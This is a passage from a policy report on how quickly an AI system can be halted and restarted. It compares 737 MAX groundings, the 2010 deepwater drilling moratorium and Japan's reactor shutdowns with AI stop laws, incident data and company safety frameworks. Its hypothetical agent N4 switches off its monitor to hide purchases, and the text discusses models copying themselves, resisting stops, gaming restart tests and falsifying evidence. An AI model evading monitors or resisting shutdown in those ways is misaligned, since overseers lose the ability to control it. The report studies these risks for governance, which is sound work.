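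The same politics may also cause both a crisis and the weak response to it. *The Political Economy of Financial Crises* argues that policymakers often shape financial rules to favour influential groups, which leaves the system vulnerable, and that political pressures then delay or limit intervention. In such a country, removing a veto player might not speed up the response.

Northmoor has a comparable problem. Companies with weak internal checks may receive more warnings because they test their models less carefully before release, and they may also respond more slowly. A simple comparison would then overstate how much checks speed up a halt. If strong checks instead prevented all but the most difficult failures, the comparison would understate their effect.

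### Passing a reform and ordering a halt

Most of the financial evidence concerns governments that needed new legislation or a cabinet agreement, but an emergency halt may need only an order under existing powers. The Philippines took both kinds of measure. President Fidel Ramos cut departments' non-staff spending by 25 per cent on his own authority, because he needed congressional consent to exceed the budget but not to underspend it. The central bank tightened its supervision of banks under powers that Congress had already delegated. But an income tax law that the International Monetary Fund considered essential did not pass until December 1997, five months after the currency fell. MacIntyre judged that the law was late but apparently not too late.

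Five months would be far too long if N4's agents were evading control. The number of veto players over legislation would then matter mainly before the warning, when the legislature decided whether to grant the power to order a halt. Afterwards, the speed of a halt would depend on who held that power and whether they were willing to use it.

Japan's banking crisis shows that regulators with the authority to act may not use it. Property and share prices collapsed in 1992, but regulators took another five years to act strongly. Winkler argues that they already had the power to intervene. Banks were still paying dividends in 1997, when they lost almost 9.7 trillion yen. Thailand's finance ministers did give orders, but their coalition partners prevented them from carrying those orders out.

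These cases suggest that the financial evidence applies most directly to a pause in the United States, where Congress might have to pass a law during the emergency. Ramos's spending cuts or an emergency lockdown are closer comparisons for the European Union, where the Commission already has the necessary powers. The Thai suspensions are also relevant there, because a national government that wanted its hospitals to keep using N4 could press for delays or exemptions even if it could not veto the Commission's order.

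## Stops and restarts in other hazardous industries

Regulators in aviation, offshore drilling and nuclear power have all had to halt machines already in use before anyone fully understood the danger. They acted mostly under existing powers, so their decisions resemble an emergency AI pause more closely than a banking reform does.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157. In both accidents, faulty sensor readings caused flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly. In the first days after the second crash, however, nobody had yet established that the crashes shared a cause.

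The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the 737 MAX, and other regulators had largely relied on its work. But each country controls its own airspace and airlines, so foreign regulators could ground the aircraft without the FAA's consent. China did so first. Caixin Global's *China Grounds Boeing 737 Max Planes After Deadly Ethiopia Crash* (2019) reported that China's regulator told Chinese airlines to stop flying the MAX 8 by 6 p.m. on 11 March, about 28 hours after the crash in Ethiopia.

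The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) suspended 737 MAX flights from the evening of 12 March, about 61 hours after the crash. EASA's directive for foreign airlines, *Boeing 737-8 MAX and 737-9 MAX* (2019), covered flights into, within and out of the EU. The agency issued it without its full consultation process. Canada acted on 13 March, and the FAA followed a few hours later, about 85 hours after the crash. Ethiopian Airlines and Cayman Airways grounded their own aircraft without waiting for a regulator, according to DW's *China orders grounding of all Boeing 737 MAX 8 planes*.

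The regulators that acted first had the least evidence. China's regulator said only that both aircraft were new and had crashed around take-off, and that the accidents therefore had "some degree of similarity" (quoted in Oman Observer's *China orders airlines to suspend use of Boeing 737 MAX 8 aircraft*). EASA reasoned that it could not exclude similar causes. Canada had satellite tracking data that showed possible but unproven similarities. The FAA also had evidence from the wreckage about the aircraft's configuration just after take-off. Even so, in its order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), the FAA claimed only "some similarities" that needed further investigation. It wanted more evidence than the other regulators did, but not proof of a cause.

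Some of the FAA's engineers had wanted to act sooner. In 2023 the US Department of Transportation's inspector general reported that one of them had drafted an analysis putting the risk of deaths at 13 times the agency's standard. According to Airlinerwatch (2023), managers never reviewed it because the engineer lacked the detailed flight data needed to finish it. Flying's *FAA Overruled Engineers on Boeing 737 Max Grounding, DOT Watchdog Says* described officials rejecting their engineers' advice, while AVweb's *DOT’s Third FAA Review Suggests ‘Lessons Learned’ From 737 Max* described them waiting for better data. The inspector general found that waiting was the FAA's usual process but called it outdated, according to CNN (2023). In either case, foreign regulators protected their passengers sooner because they could apply a different standard of evidence.

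Each of these regulators could also have grounded the aircraft on its own after the Lion Air crash, but none did so in the 132 days before the second crash. The FAA instead ordered changes to the flight manual. One crash is much weaker evidence of a design fault than two, and the other regulators depended heavily on Boeing and the FAA for technical information. As in the models of shared error, this reliance on the same source meant that they offered less protection than the same number of fully independent regulators would have.

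Each regulator could also ground only part of the 737 MAX fleet. China's order grounded the 96 aircraft that Chinese airlines had, but those in Europe and America stayed in service. If a grounding had required unanimous agreement among the regulators, the whole fleet could have kept flying for 85 hours after the second crash. If any one regulator could have grounded the aircraft worldwide, the fleet would have stopped after 28 hours. It is hard to tell whether the early bans put pressure on the FAA. Fortune (2019) reported that the FAA still saw no safety issue after the European ban, and the new evidence arrived on the day the agency changed its position.

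### Returning the aircraft to service

The FAA's order had no expiry date and remained in force until the agency rescinded it on 18 November 2020, after 616 days. Perez points out that the return to service depended on evidence that Boeing had removed the risk, not on investigators completing their work.

The FAA's *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* (2020) lifted the grounding, but airlines still had to make the required changes to each aircraft, train their pilots and carry out maintenance before flying it again. Boeing had changed the software and the routing of some wires, among other things. The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Reading Room* also lists a sensor test and a flight without passengers as requirements for each aircraft.

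Other countries decided for themselves when the 737 MAX could fly again. Brazil approved it within days of the FAA. Canada and the EU waited until January 2021 and added requirements, including a way for pilots to silence a distracting stall warning. China approved the design changes in December 2021, but its airlines did not resume passenger flights until January 2023, 46 months after the grounding. The pandemic and poor relations with the United States may explain part of the delay.

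China's long refusal did not keep American aircraft on the ground. Similarly, if one country refused to let the hypothetical N4 resume, the halt would continue only there, unless Northmoor needed every country's approval before resuming anywhere.

The US grounding lasted 20 months and cost Boeing more than $20 billion, according to the Australian radio station 2LT. That figure excludes losses to airlines and passengers. But Boeing needed much of the time to correct a dangerous design, so the total does not measure the cost of the FAA's restart procedure. It is an even worse measure of the cost of a false stop, because the danger was real.

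### The deepwater drilling moratorium

On 20 April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people and started a huge oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. In early May, US Secretary of the Interior Ken Salazar stopped issuing permits for new offshore wells. On 28 May, 38 days after the explosion, he ordered a six-month halt to drilling new wells in water more than 500 feet (about 150 metres) deep.

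Federal law allowed the department to suspend drilling that threatened serious, irreparable or immediate harm. Salazar therefore did not need a new law or the consent of the companies then drilling 33 wells. His order did not apply to wells already producing oil, and crews were allowed to keep drilling until they could safely close a well.

Hornbeck Offshore, which supplied ships to the drilling companies, sued on 7 June with about 40 other businesses. On 22 June, in *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar et al* (2010), Judge Martin Feldman issued a preliminary injunction, which temporarily barred the department from enforcing the moratorium. He concluded that the businesses would probably prove that the department had acted arbitrarily.

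The department's own safety report weakened its case. The report stated that seven outside experts had reviewed its recommendations, but five of them said they had never agreed to a blanket moratorium. The draft they had reviewed proposed halting only exploratory wells deeper than 1,000 feet. Feldman also found no good explanation for treating every deepwater rig as dangerous because one had failed.

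In Earthjustice's *Court Lifts Moratorium, Green Lights More Deepwater Drilling in the Gulf*, a lawyer for the environmental group compared the moratorium to grounding a fleet of jets after a crash. The comparison is imperfect because different companies operated the rigs, whereas the 737 MAX aircraft shared almost the same design. Copies of N4 would be more like the aircraft, so evidence that one copy had evaded its monitor would be a reason to suspect them all.

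Feldman's injunction removed the legal obstacle to drilling but did not give companies the confidence to pay for it. The department told its staff not to enforce the moratorium, but Salazar announced the same day that he would issue another. Six days later, an official told oil companies at a meeting that a second moratorium was coming. One industry lawyer who attended took this as a signal not to spend money on resuming work. On 8 July, the appeals court refused to suspend the injunction because the government had not shown that drilling was about to restart.

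On 12 July Salazar withdrew the first order and issued a second with the same scope and substance but a longer explanation and more evidence. He lifted it on 12 October, several weeks early. The government's lawyers, Verrilli, Dreher and Gray, write in *Brief for the Federal Respondents in Opposition* that he did so because the department had made significant progress on drilling safety, blowout containment and spill response.

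Feldman later held the department in contempt of court for its "determined disregard" of his injunction and awarded the companies about $529,000 in legal fees. In April 2013 the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit reversed the contempt ruling, two to one. Judge Leslie Southwick wrote in *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar* (2013) that the injunction had barred the department from enforcing the May order but not from adopting another, even an identical one. He added that the case would have been very different if Feldman had ruled that the department lacked the power to impose a moratorium. Judge Jennifer Elrod, dissenting, warned that the decision could encourage people to find ways around court orders. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

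The appeals court did not decide whether the second moratorium was lawful. But its ruling shows that court review does not always end a halt, because officials can correct their reasoning and issue a new order.

### What the moratorium cost

Salazar lifted the moratorium 137 days after the first order, but companies still needed permits for individual wells. The department did not approve the first deepwater well of the suspended kind until 28 February 2011, 139 days after that. The formal moratorium therefore accounted for only about half of the halt.

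A government report, *Estimating the Economic Effects of the Deepwater Drilling Moratorium* (2010), estimated that the six-month halt would reduce drilling companies' spending by $1.8 billion and might temporarily eliminate 8,000 to 12,000 jobs on the Gulf Coast. It also projected that production would fall by about 82,000 barrels of oil a day in 2011, though companies could extract that oil later.

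Joseph Mason, a finance professor at Louisiana State University, disagreed. API, the oil industry's trade association, publicised his estimate of 19,536 lost jobs and $5 billion in lost economic activity in *New Study* (2010). In a July study for the American Energy Alliance, an advocacy group, he had forecast a loss of about 8,000 jobs.

Most of the later disagreement over jobs came from the government's assumption that the true effect was only 40 to 60 per cent as large as a standard multiplier implied. Economists use multipliers to estimate how much a fall in one industry's spending reduces employment elsewhere. Knowledge Problem, an economics blog, pointed out that the government's calculation gave nearly 20,000 lost jobs with a standard multiplier. The government's assumption reduced this to between 8,000 and 12,000.

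Some evidence supported the lower figures. Drilling contractors had kept most of their crews, and employment in the five most affected Louisiana parishes rose by 0.7 per cent between April and July. Only 820 people claiming unemployment benefits in Louisiana, Mississippi and Texas blamed the moratorium. But self-employed workers could not normally claim, and the oil clean-up had created temporary jobs that concealed losses elsewhere.

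The losses may also have continued after the moratorium. Perez cites a legal study by Amanda Hale that reports about 60,000 lost jobs and a 71 per cent fall in deepwater permits. The moratorium's share of those losses is hard to separate from the effects of the spill and the new safety rules, and according to the government's report, drilling would probably have slowed even without a moratorium. None of these estimates of lost work includes the benefit of preventing any accidents that would have happened without the halt.

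### Japan's reactors after Fukushima

Japan had 54 commercial reactors when an earthquake and tsunami caused the Fukushima Daiichi accident on 11 March 2011. No one ordered all the reactors to close. In May, Prime Minister Naoto Kan asked the operator of the Hamaoka plant, which is in an area at high risk of earthquakes, to shut it down. He had no legal power to require this, but the company agreed within days.

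Most of the other reactors stopped when their permission to run lapsed. The law required operators to shut each reactor for inspection about every 13 months, and after the accident the operators could not get agreement to restart them. The last reactor went offline on 5 May 2012, almost 14 months after the accident. Two reactors at the Oi plant ran again between July 2012 and September 2013.

To restart, a reactor then had to pass a review under new safety standards by the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which began work in September 2012. Companies also sought the consent of the prefecture's governor and the host town. Local governments had no statutory veto, but custom and their agreements with the companies made a restart without their consent very difficult. Residents could also ask a court to block a restart or stop a reactor.

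The first reactor to restart under the new standards was Sendai 1, in August 2015. The regulator took about 14 months to approve its safety plans, and the town and governor consented within the next two months. Further technical reviews and inspections took most of the nine months that followed. In this case, the safety review caused most of the delay, and local consent added little.

At Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, local consent took far longer. The regulator approved the safety plans for two of its reactors in December 2017, but the governor of Niigata did not agree to a restart until November 2025. One of the reactors restarted in January 2026. The regulator was responsible for part of the delay, because it barred the operator from running the plant between 2021 and 2023 after security failures.

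A governor could delay a reactor's restart by withholding consent, but once the reactor was running, the governor could only ask the operator to shut it down. In 2016 the new governor of Kagoshima, whose predecessor could have delayed the Sendai plant's restart, asked its operator to shut the plant down immediately. The operator refused. Northmoor's board has the same difficulty with N4.

### The Otsu injunction

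Courts could bar a restart, a power the governor lacked. In April 2015 the district court in Fukui, Japan, barred Kansai Electric from restarting two reactors at Takahama. Another judge at the same court lifted the ban on 24 December, two days after the governor had consented to the restart. Takahama 3 restarted on 29 January 2016. Takahama 4 followed in February but shut down automatically three days later because of an electrical fault.

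On 9 March the district court in Otsu, in the neighbouring prefecture of Shiga, ordered Kansai Electric not to run either reactor. The company shut down Takahama 3 the next day. It was the first time a Japanese court had stopped a running reactor. The 29 residents who brought the case lived in Shiga, whose governor had no say over the restart, although part of the prefecture lay within 30 kilometres of the plant. The court therefore gave people outside the consent process a way to stop the reactors.

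The judges held that Kansai Electric had not adequately shown that the reactors were safe. They questioned the company's earthquake assumptions and accident preparations, and criticised the official evacuation planning. The regulator still considered the plant compliant, but its approval could not override the injunction.

The Osaka High Court reversed the injunction on 28 March 2017. It found nothing unreasonable in the regulator's standards and accepted that the plant met them. Takahama 4 restarted in May and Takahama 3 on 6 June, 70 days after the ruling. Takahama 3 had shut down within a day of the injunction and stayed off for almost 15 months.

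Kansai Electric cancelled a planned price cut after the Otsu ruling, then reduced its prices by an average of about 4 per cent in August 2017, once both reactors were running. The economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated that higher electricity prices after the wider shutdown caused at least 1,280 additional deaths in 21 Japanese cities between 2011 and 2014, because people used less heating in cold weather. Their estimate depends on how much of the price rise they attribute to the closures, and it excludes any nuclear accident the closures may have prevented. Even so, it suggests that a long halt may not always be the safe choice.

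### Stop and restart times compared

| Case | Time to a halt | Who could permit a restart | Length of the halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX | 28 hours after the second crash in China, 85 in the United States | Each regulator, for its own territory | 20 months in the United States, 46 in China |
| Deepwater drilling | 38 days after the explosion | The Secretary of the Interior, then his department for each well | 4.5 months to the end of the moratorium, 9 to the first new permit |
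| Takahama 3 | 1 day after the court's order | The courts, with the regulator's approval already in place | 15 months |
| Japan's reactors as a group | Almost 14 months after the accident | The regulator and, in practice, the governor and host town | More than 4 years from the accident to the first restart under the new standards |

The aviation case best supports the idea that a halt comes sooner when many bodies can each order one independently. China and the EU acted before the regulator with the most information about the aircraft. The Otsu case also shows how quickly one body can stop a system when it needs no one else's consent. But a single decision-maker can be slow. Salazar took more than five weeks to halt the drilling of existing wells, mainly because he was waiting for a safety review.

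Requiring several parties to approve a restart can prolong a halt, as Kashiwazaki-Kariwa shows, but the number of parties explains only part of the difference in how long halts last. The FAA took 20 months to lift its order, although it could do so alone. When it grounded another Boeing aircraft, the 787, over battery failures in 2013, Boeing had a more limited fault to correct, and the aircraft returned after about three months. At Sendai, technical reviews took much longer than local consent. A fair test would have to separate the time spent making a system safe from the time spent waiting for permission afterwards.

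These cases are also an unrepresentative sample. People remember the 737 MAX because regulators left it flying after the first crash. If they had grounded it then and prevented the second crash, critics might now call the grounding an expensive overreaction. The 787 grounding is less famous, perhaps because nobody died. According to The Air Current's *China's aviation regulator orders grounding of 737 Max*, two Japanese airlines stopped flying the 787 before the FAA acted. A better sample would include every emergency order that aviation regulators issued over a decade and the warnings they decided not to act on.

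All three histories began with a fatal accident, which made the danger obvious and a halt easier to justify. Northmoor's engineer has only an eleven-minute gap in a log as evidence. Regulators might therefore disagree about N4 for longer than aviation regulators did about an aircraft that had crashed twice.

Some steps in stopping the machines safely were harder than others. Aircraft in the air had to land, and drilling crews had to secure their wells. The reactors running at Fukushima shut down automatically when the earthquake struck, but their fuel overheated after the plant lost its cooling. N4 would similarly need a procedure for orders already in progress.

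Unlike aircraft and reactors, an AI model might copy itself or resist being stopped. China could count its 96 grounded jets, but Northmoor might not know whether N4 had copied itself to another company's servers. The evidence for a restart was also more trustworthy for the 737 MAX, because a model that had learned to evade its monitors might recognise a test and behave better than usual to pass it.

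## What laws, company rules and incident records say about stop powers

The FAA already had the legal power to ground the 737 MAX by its own order. Few rules on AI give anyone a comparable power. Of the forty laws, standards and company policies in Perez's survey, only seven contain binding requirements about stopping: the EU's AI Act, two Korean acts, two sets of Chinese measures, a Vietnamese law and a California statute on labelling AI-generated content.

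He counted a rule if it let a public authority order a halt, required a company to carry one out, or required developers to build in the ability to halt. Four of the seven apply only to a service or to how a customer uses it. Under California's AI Transparency Act, for example, a developer must revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has disabled a system's labelling, but the system keeps running for everyone else. The EU act, the older Korean act and the Vietnamese law cover systems in operation. Only the EU act has a binding provision on stopping general-purpose models, the category that includes Northmoor's N4.

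The share of seven in forty depends on what Perez chose to count. Thirteen of the forty are American state statutes on companion chatbots, and counting them as one would make the share seven in 28. He also left out laws that cover AI only incidentally, so governments may have more ways to stop a model than the survey includes. In June 2026, for instance, the US government used export controls against two Anthropic models.

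### What stopped harmful systems

Perez also studied how often anyone stops an AI system that is causing harm. He used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses, which held 1,480 incidents in May 2026. He set aside 80 to develop his coding rules and removed another 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, read the same reports on each incident without seeing each other's answers. They recorded what had stopped the system, if anything, and whether a stop would have been possible. Where they disagreed, Perez decided some cases himself and settled others with rules he had registered in advance. If no rule applied, he chose the answer less favourable to his argument.

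Nothing stopped the system in 972 incidents, or 80 per cent. A stop counted only if it interrupted the harm. In 2016, for example, a security robot at a California shopping mall ran into a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall took its robots out of use within days, but the incident still counted as one without a stop.

Of the 241 stops, 76 were decisions by private organisations, such as a developer withdrawing its product. Government agencies ordered 58 and courts ordered 41, while platforms and cloud suppliers cut off 34 systems. Automatic cut-offs inside the system, the category closest to a kill switch, accounted for the fewest, at 32.

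In 340 of the incidents without a stop, somebody could have stopped the system but did not. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but either nobody had the authority to require it or nobody had built a way to do it. The share of incidents in each group varied greatly with the kind of harm.

| Kind of harm | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share missing authority |
|---|---|---|---|
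| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| All | 506 | 126 | 80% |

N4 most resembles the 120 incidents involving agentic systems, which pursue a goal over several steps with little supervision. Somebody stopped the system in 32 per cent of these, compared with 18 per cent of incidents involving non-agentic systems. Perez's figures imply that in 47 of the 82 agentic incidents without a stop, somebody had the power to stop the system but did not use it. In another 30 the technology to stop it was missing, and in five nobody had the authority. Unused power was the most common problem, which is consistent with the volunteer's dilemma. However, Perez's rule for unresolved disagreements tended to put cases in the "available but not used" group. Two-thirds of the agentic incidents also involved physical harm, often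 from vehicles or robots.

The coding is also uncertain. Before Perez resolved their disagreements, the two models agreed on what stopped the system in 80 per cent of incidents, but on whether a stop was feasible in only 60 per cent. Their agreement scores were 0.46 and 0.32, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, although such scores tend to be low when most cases fall into one category. Perez also rechecked 24 incidents, most of them difficult, on which the models had agreed, and overruled them in five.

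The finding that stops were rare is more secure than the finding that authority was usually missing. Under one coding rule, deepfakes and other AI-generated content spread through platforms went into the "authority missing" group. Both models cited this rule in 249 of the group's 506 cases. If all 249 were counted as missing technology instead, the share missing authority would fall from 80 to 41 per cent. By contrast, among the 677 incidents that both models coded identically, 83 per cent had no stop.

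The database over-represents failures, because journalists seldom report a system that somebody switched off in time. Only two incidents involved a system resisting a stop: a Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer in San Francisco, and xAI's chatbot Grok kept returning to a political topic despite its operators' first attempts to correct it. The data also end before the attack on Hugging Face. Most importantly for this report, Perez did not record how many parties had to consent to each stop, so the study cannot show whether stops become rarer as that number rises.

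### The European Union

Article 93 of the AI Act empowers the European Commission to have a general-purpose model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with an annual turnover of €10 billion, the maximum would be €300 million, or about eleven days' turnover.

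The Commission does not need the consent of national governments or the developer, so Article 93 gives it stop power within the EU market. Northmoor could still sell N4 elsewhere. The power might not cover N5 while only Northmoor's own staff used the model, because the article concerns models available on the market.

Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems, a category the act defines mainly by use, so that a human overseer can interrupt them "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings them to a safe state. No public authority can order the overseer to press the button. The act does not define a safe state, which could matter for N4 if somebody stopped it after it had placed half of a hospital's order. N4 might not have to meet the stop requirement, though, because the act's list of high-risk uses includes emergency patient triage but not purchasing.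 Amendments in 2026 postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

National authorities can also act against a high-risk system, but more slowly. If they find that a system breaks the rules and presents a risk, they must first tell the company to correct, withdraw or recall it, and can allow up to fifteen working days for this. If the company does not comply, they can impose their own restrictions. Perez points out that the act sets out who must notify whom but does not require anyone to confirm that the system has stopped.

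Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models also promise to withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall a model if its systemic risks are unacceptable, and the code lists loss of human control among those risks. However, each company judges for itself whether its model's risks are acceptable. Northmoor could read the log, decide that a software fault was the more likely explanation, and leave N4 running without breaking its promise.

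### South Korea, Vietnam and China

South Korea has a law closer to an emergency stop order. Under Article 60 of its Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, the head of any central government agency may ask a developer, provider or user to activate an "emergency shutdown" to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to.

Any of these agencies can act alone, so the error models would predict few missed stops. Perez is more doubtful, because the law spreads the power across the whole government without creating an institution to use it. Each agency could reasonably expect another, with more technical knowledge, to act first. An agency might also ask for a shutdown that the company has no reliable way to perform, because under this article the science minister can recommend, but not require, that companies build an emergency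 shutdown function.

Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, in force since March 2026, divides responsibility for stopping a system more clearly. After a serious incident, Article 12 requires developers and providers to fix, suspend or recall the system promptly and notify the authorities. Government agencies can also require a temporary suspension or recall when necessary. For systems in use before the law took effect, a transitional rule lets the state suspend operations if it finds a risk of serious harm, even if no incident has occurred. The rule lasts for twelve months, or eighteen in healthcare, education and finance.

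The difference between an incident and a risk would matter for N4. An agent that switched off its monitor for eleven minutes and overspent has caused little harm so far. If an official decided this was not a serious incident, Article 12 would not yet apply, although the transitional rule might.

China has more control over release than the other countries in the survey. Its 2023 measures on generative AI provide for security assessments and algorithm filing, and officials assess services against detailed requirements at filing. The measures also let regulators suspend a service if its provider refuses to correct violations or the circumstances are serious. Perez notes that these rules mainly control information. Measures on human-like chatbots, in force since July 2026, address safety more directly. They require a provider that discovers a major security threat to limit or stop the service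 and keep the relevant records.

### The United States

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, provides for a voluntary arrangement in which developers could give the government access to certain frontier models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The same section rules out using the arrangement as authority for a mandatory licence or permit, so the government gains a chance to examine a model but no veto over its release. The order divides AI security work among five senior officials without naming a leader.

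California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and New York's RAISE Act requires them to report to an office within the Department of Financial Services. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Perez notes that neither law specifies what the recipient should do next. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes Illinois's frontier law, SB 315, as similar to California's.

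Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It recommends four layers of control: internal safeguards, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, and the National Law Review points out that it creates no penalties and designates no agency to supervise the companies. It also doesn't specify what the board committee must do if an auditor finds a serious problem.

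The accord lets each company choose its auditor. Rif Saurous of the evaluation group METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that the work continues.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Congressmen Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, in July 2026. On 26 November it was still with the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants the House to pass it before the current Congress ends in early January.

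The bill summarized in Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) would require companies to maintain the ability to throttle, suspend or shut down the most powerful AI systems. It would cover systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. After certain incidents, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown. The Secretary would have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence but would not need their consent. Ignoring an emergency order could cost a company $20 million a day.

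Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* lists several possible triggers, including at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage. The Secretary could also act without any damage if a system sabotaged an instruction to shut down, pursued a goal its developer had not intended, or concealed its actions from a monitoring system. N4's conduct would probably qualify if the agent had switched off the monitor to hide its purchases. If a software fault was responsible, it would be much less clear whether the conduct qualified. The Secretary would have to decide which explanation was correct before issuing an order.

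The order would have to be proportionate, so the Secretary might first tell Northmoor to disable N4's purchasing tools. Northmoor would carry out the order itself, preserve the model's weights and records, and confirm that it had complied. Officials could check its compliance through audits and site inspections.

The bill might not have covered the attack that prompted it, because it excludes incidents during structured testing and applies to systems offered to outside customers. The attack on Hugging Face began in an internal test of a model that, as Broadband Breakfast notes, OpenAI had not released. Similarly, the Secretary probably could not stop N5 if it escaped from Northmoor's test servers before release.

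### California's proposed stop order

In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their largest models. In September 2026 he ordered state agencies to draft recommendations on the same subject, and he presented the results on 18 November. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the recommendations include independent testing throughout a model's development, limits on using AI to design its successors, and a state power to order emergency shutdowns.

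The shutdown power is for cases where a company refuses to contain a dangerous system, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Developers would have to show in advance that they could shut down their models, and would have to report a critical incident within 48 hours instead of 15 days. State officials might also assign auditors to companies, which would reduce the pressure that Saurous described.

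Under the proposal described in UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials could order an emergency shutdown only with compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. They would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the danger and lift the order once the danger had passed. A developer could challenge the order in court, but it would take effect immediately.

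That last rule in California's proposal would keep N4 off during a dispute unless a court suspended the order, so Northmoor would have a reason to produce its evidence quickly. If a stop order needed a judge's approval first, N4 would run while the lawyers argued, and Northmoor would benefit from delay. Under California's rule, the hospitals would be harmed if the state was wrong to stop N4.

None of this is law. California's legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Congress could limit what they do. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would require developers of frontier models to report incidents and submit to independent review. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), it would also bring the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws under federal control. The version introduced in July would stop states from adding new obligations on transparency,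 audits and incident reporting, though one of the bill's sponsors has since proposed keeping state rules that give more protection. The July version does not list the power to order a shutdown among the subjects closed to states, so the bill's effect on California's plan is uncertain.

Lieu has asked the industry whether it would prefer one federal rule or fifty state ones. The number of states matters for stop orders because each state could issue one by mistake. If each of the fifty states could halt N4 nationwide, and each independently did so in 1 per cent of false alarms, at least one state would halt it in about 40 per cent of false alarms. Requiring compelling evidence would reduce that figure, as would having states share the evidence before they acted.

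### Company rules

Frontier AI companies' safety frameworks differ in what would lead a company to halt development of a model or withhold it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, dated April 2025, commits the company to halting development of a model that reaches the "Critical" capability threshold until the company has specified suitable safeguards. Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, updated in April 2026, the company judges the remaining risk before deployment and withholds the model if that risk is unacceptable.

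Under the July 2026 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's commitment to delay development and deployment depends partly on its competitors. The policy describes three situations that competitors might be in, and Anthropic promises to delay as needed in two of them. A rival that refuses to slow down can therefore affect whether Anthropic has committed to a delay, even though the rival has no vote at Anthropic.

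The policy also acknowledges that AI systems might eventually do much of the research behind their own risk assessments, and might be able to hide evidence. It therefore requires very strong evidence, which Perez considers inadequate against a system that can falsify evidence. Northmoor's engineer had a better safeguard, a copy of the log that the agent could not edit.

A company can interpret or revise its own framework, so the framework alone does not create a second decision-maker. OpenAI and Anthropic have also created bodies intended to be more independent of management.

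OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the non-profit foundation that controls the company. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it strengthened the committee's position through undertakings to the attorneys general of Delaware and California. The committee can require safety measures, including halting a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Formally, this makes it a veto player over new models. Whether it could withdraw a model already in service is less certain, because the relevant undertaking refers to releases.

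The committee's independence is also limited. When the arrangement began, most of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, though the committee's chair did not. If the committee and the board want similar things, the committee's veto will change few decisions, as Tsebelis's absorption argument implies. The attorneys general can monitor whether OpenAI keeps its promises, but they did not gain a vote on individual models.

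According to Anthropic's 2023 description, the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company and would gain the right to elect a majority of its board. They do not vote on releases and cannot order the company to halt a model. If the chief executive refused to halt a dangerous model, the trustees would have to depend on their chosen directors to overrule or replace him, which could take too long in an emergency. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

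Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, whose management and board have the final say over its models. Google DeepMind's framework gives no outside body a veto.

### A veto for researchers

Sahoo and colleagues propose letting researchers and affected communities block military uses of AI research. The veto would cover the transfer and deployment of the work, but not the research itself or its publication. A committee could use it only under conditions set in advance, such as credible evidence of military integration or a likely breach of international law. The committee's decisions could be appealed, and its members would be protected from retaliation.

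The committees would include people from the communities most exposed to surveillance or autonomous weapons, with the same voting power as technical experts. Universities could set them up by changing their contracts, and funders could make grants conditional on having one, so the plan would not need a treaty.

Sahoo and colleagues argue that voluntary restraint fails because an institution that turns down military work loses money to competitors that accept it. In their model, each institution chooses a level of restraint *r* between 0 and 1. If its competitors' average restraint is *r̄*, its payoff is

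*β*(1 − *r*)*r̄* + *γr* − *κr*².

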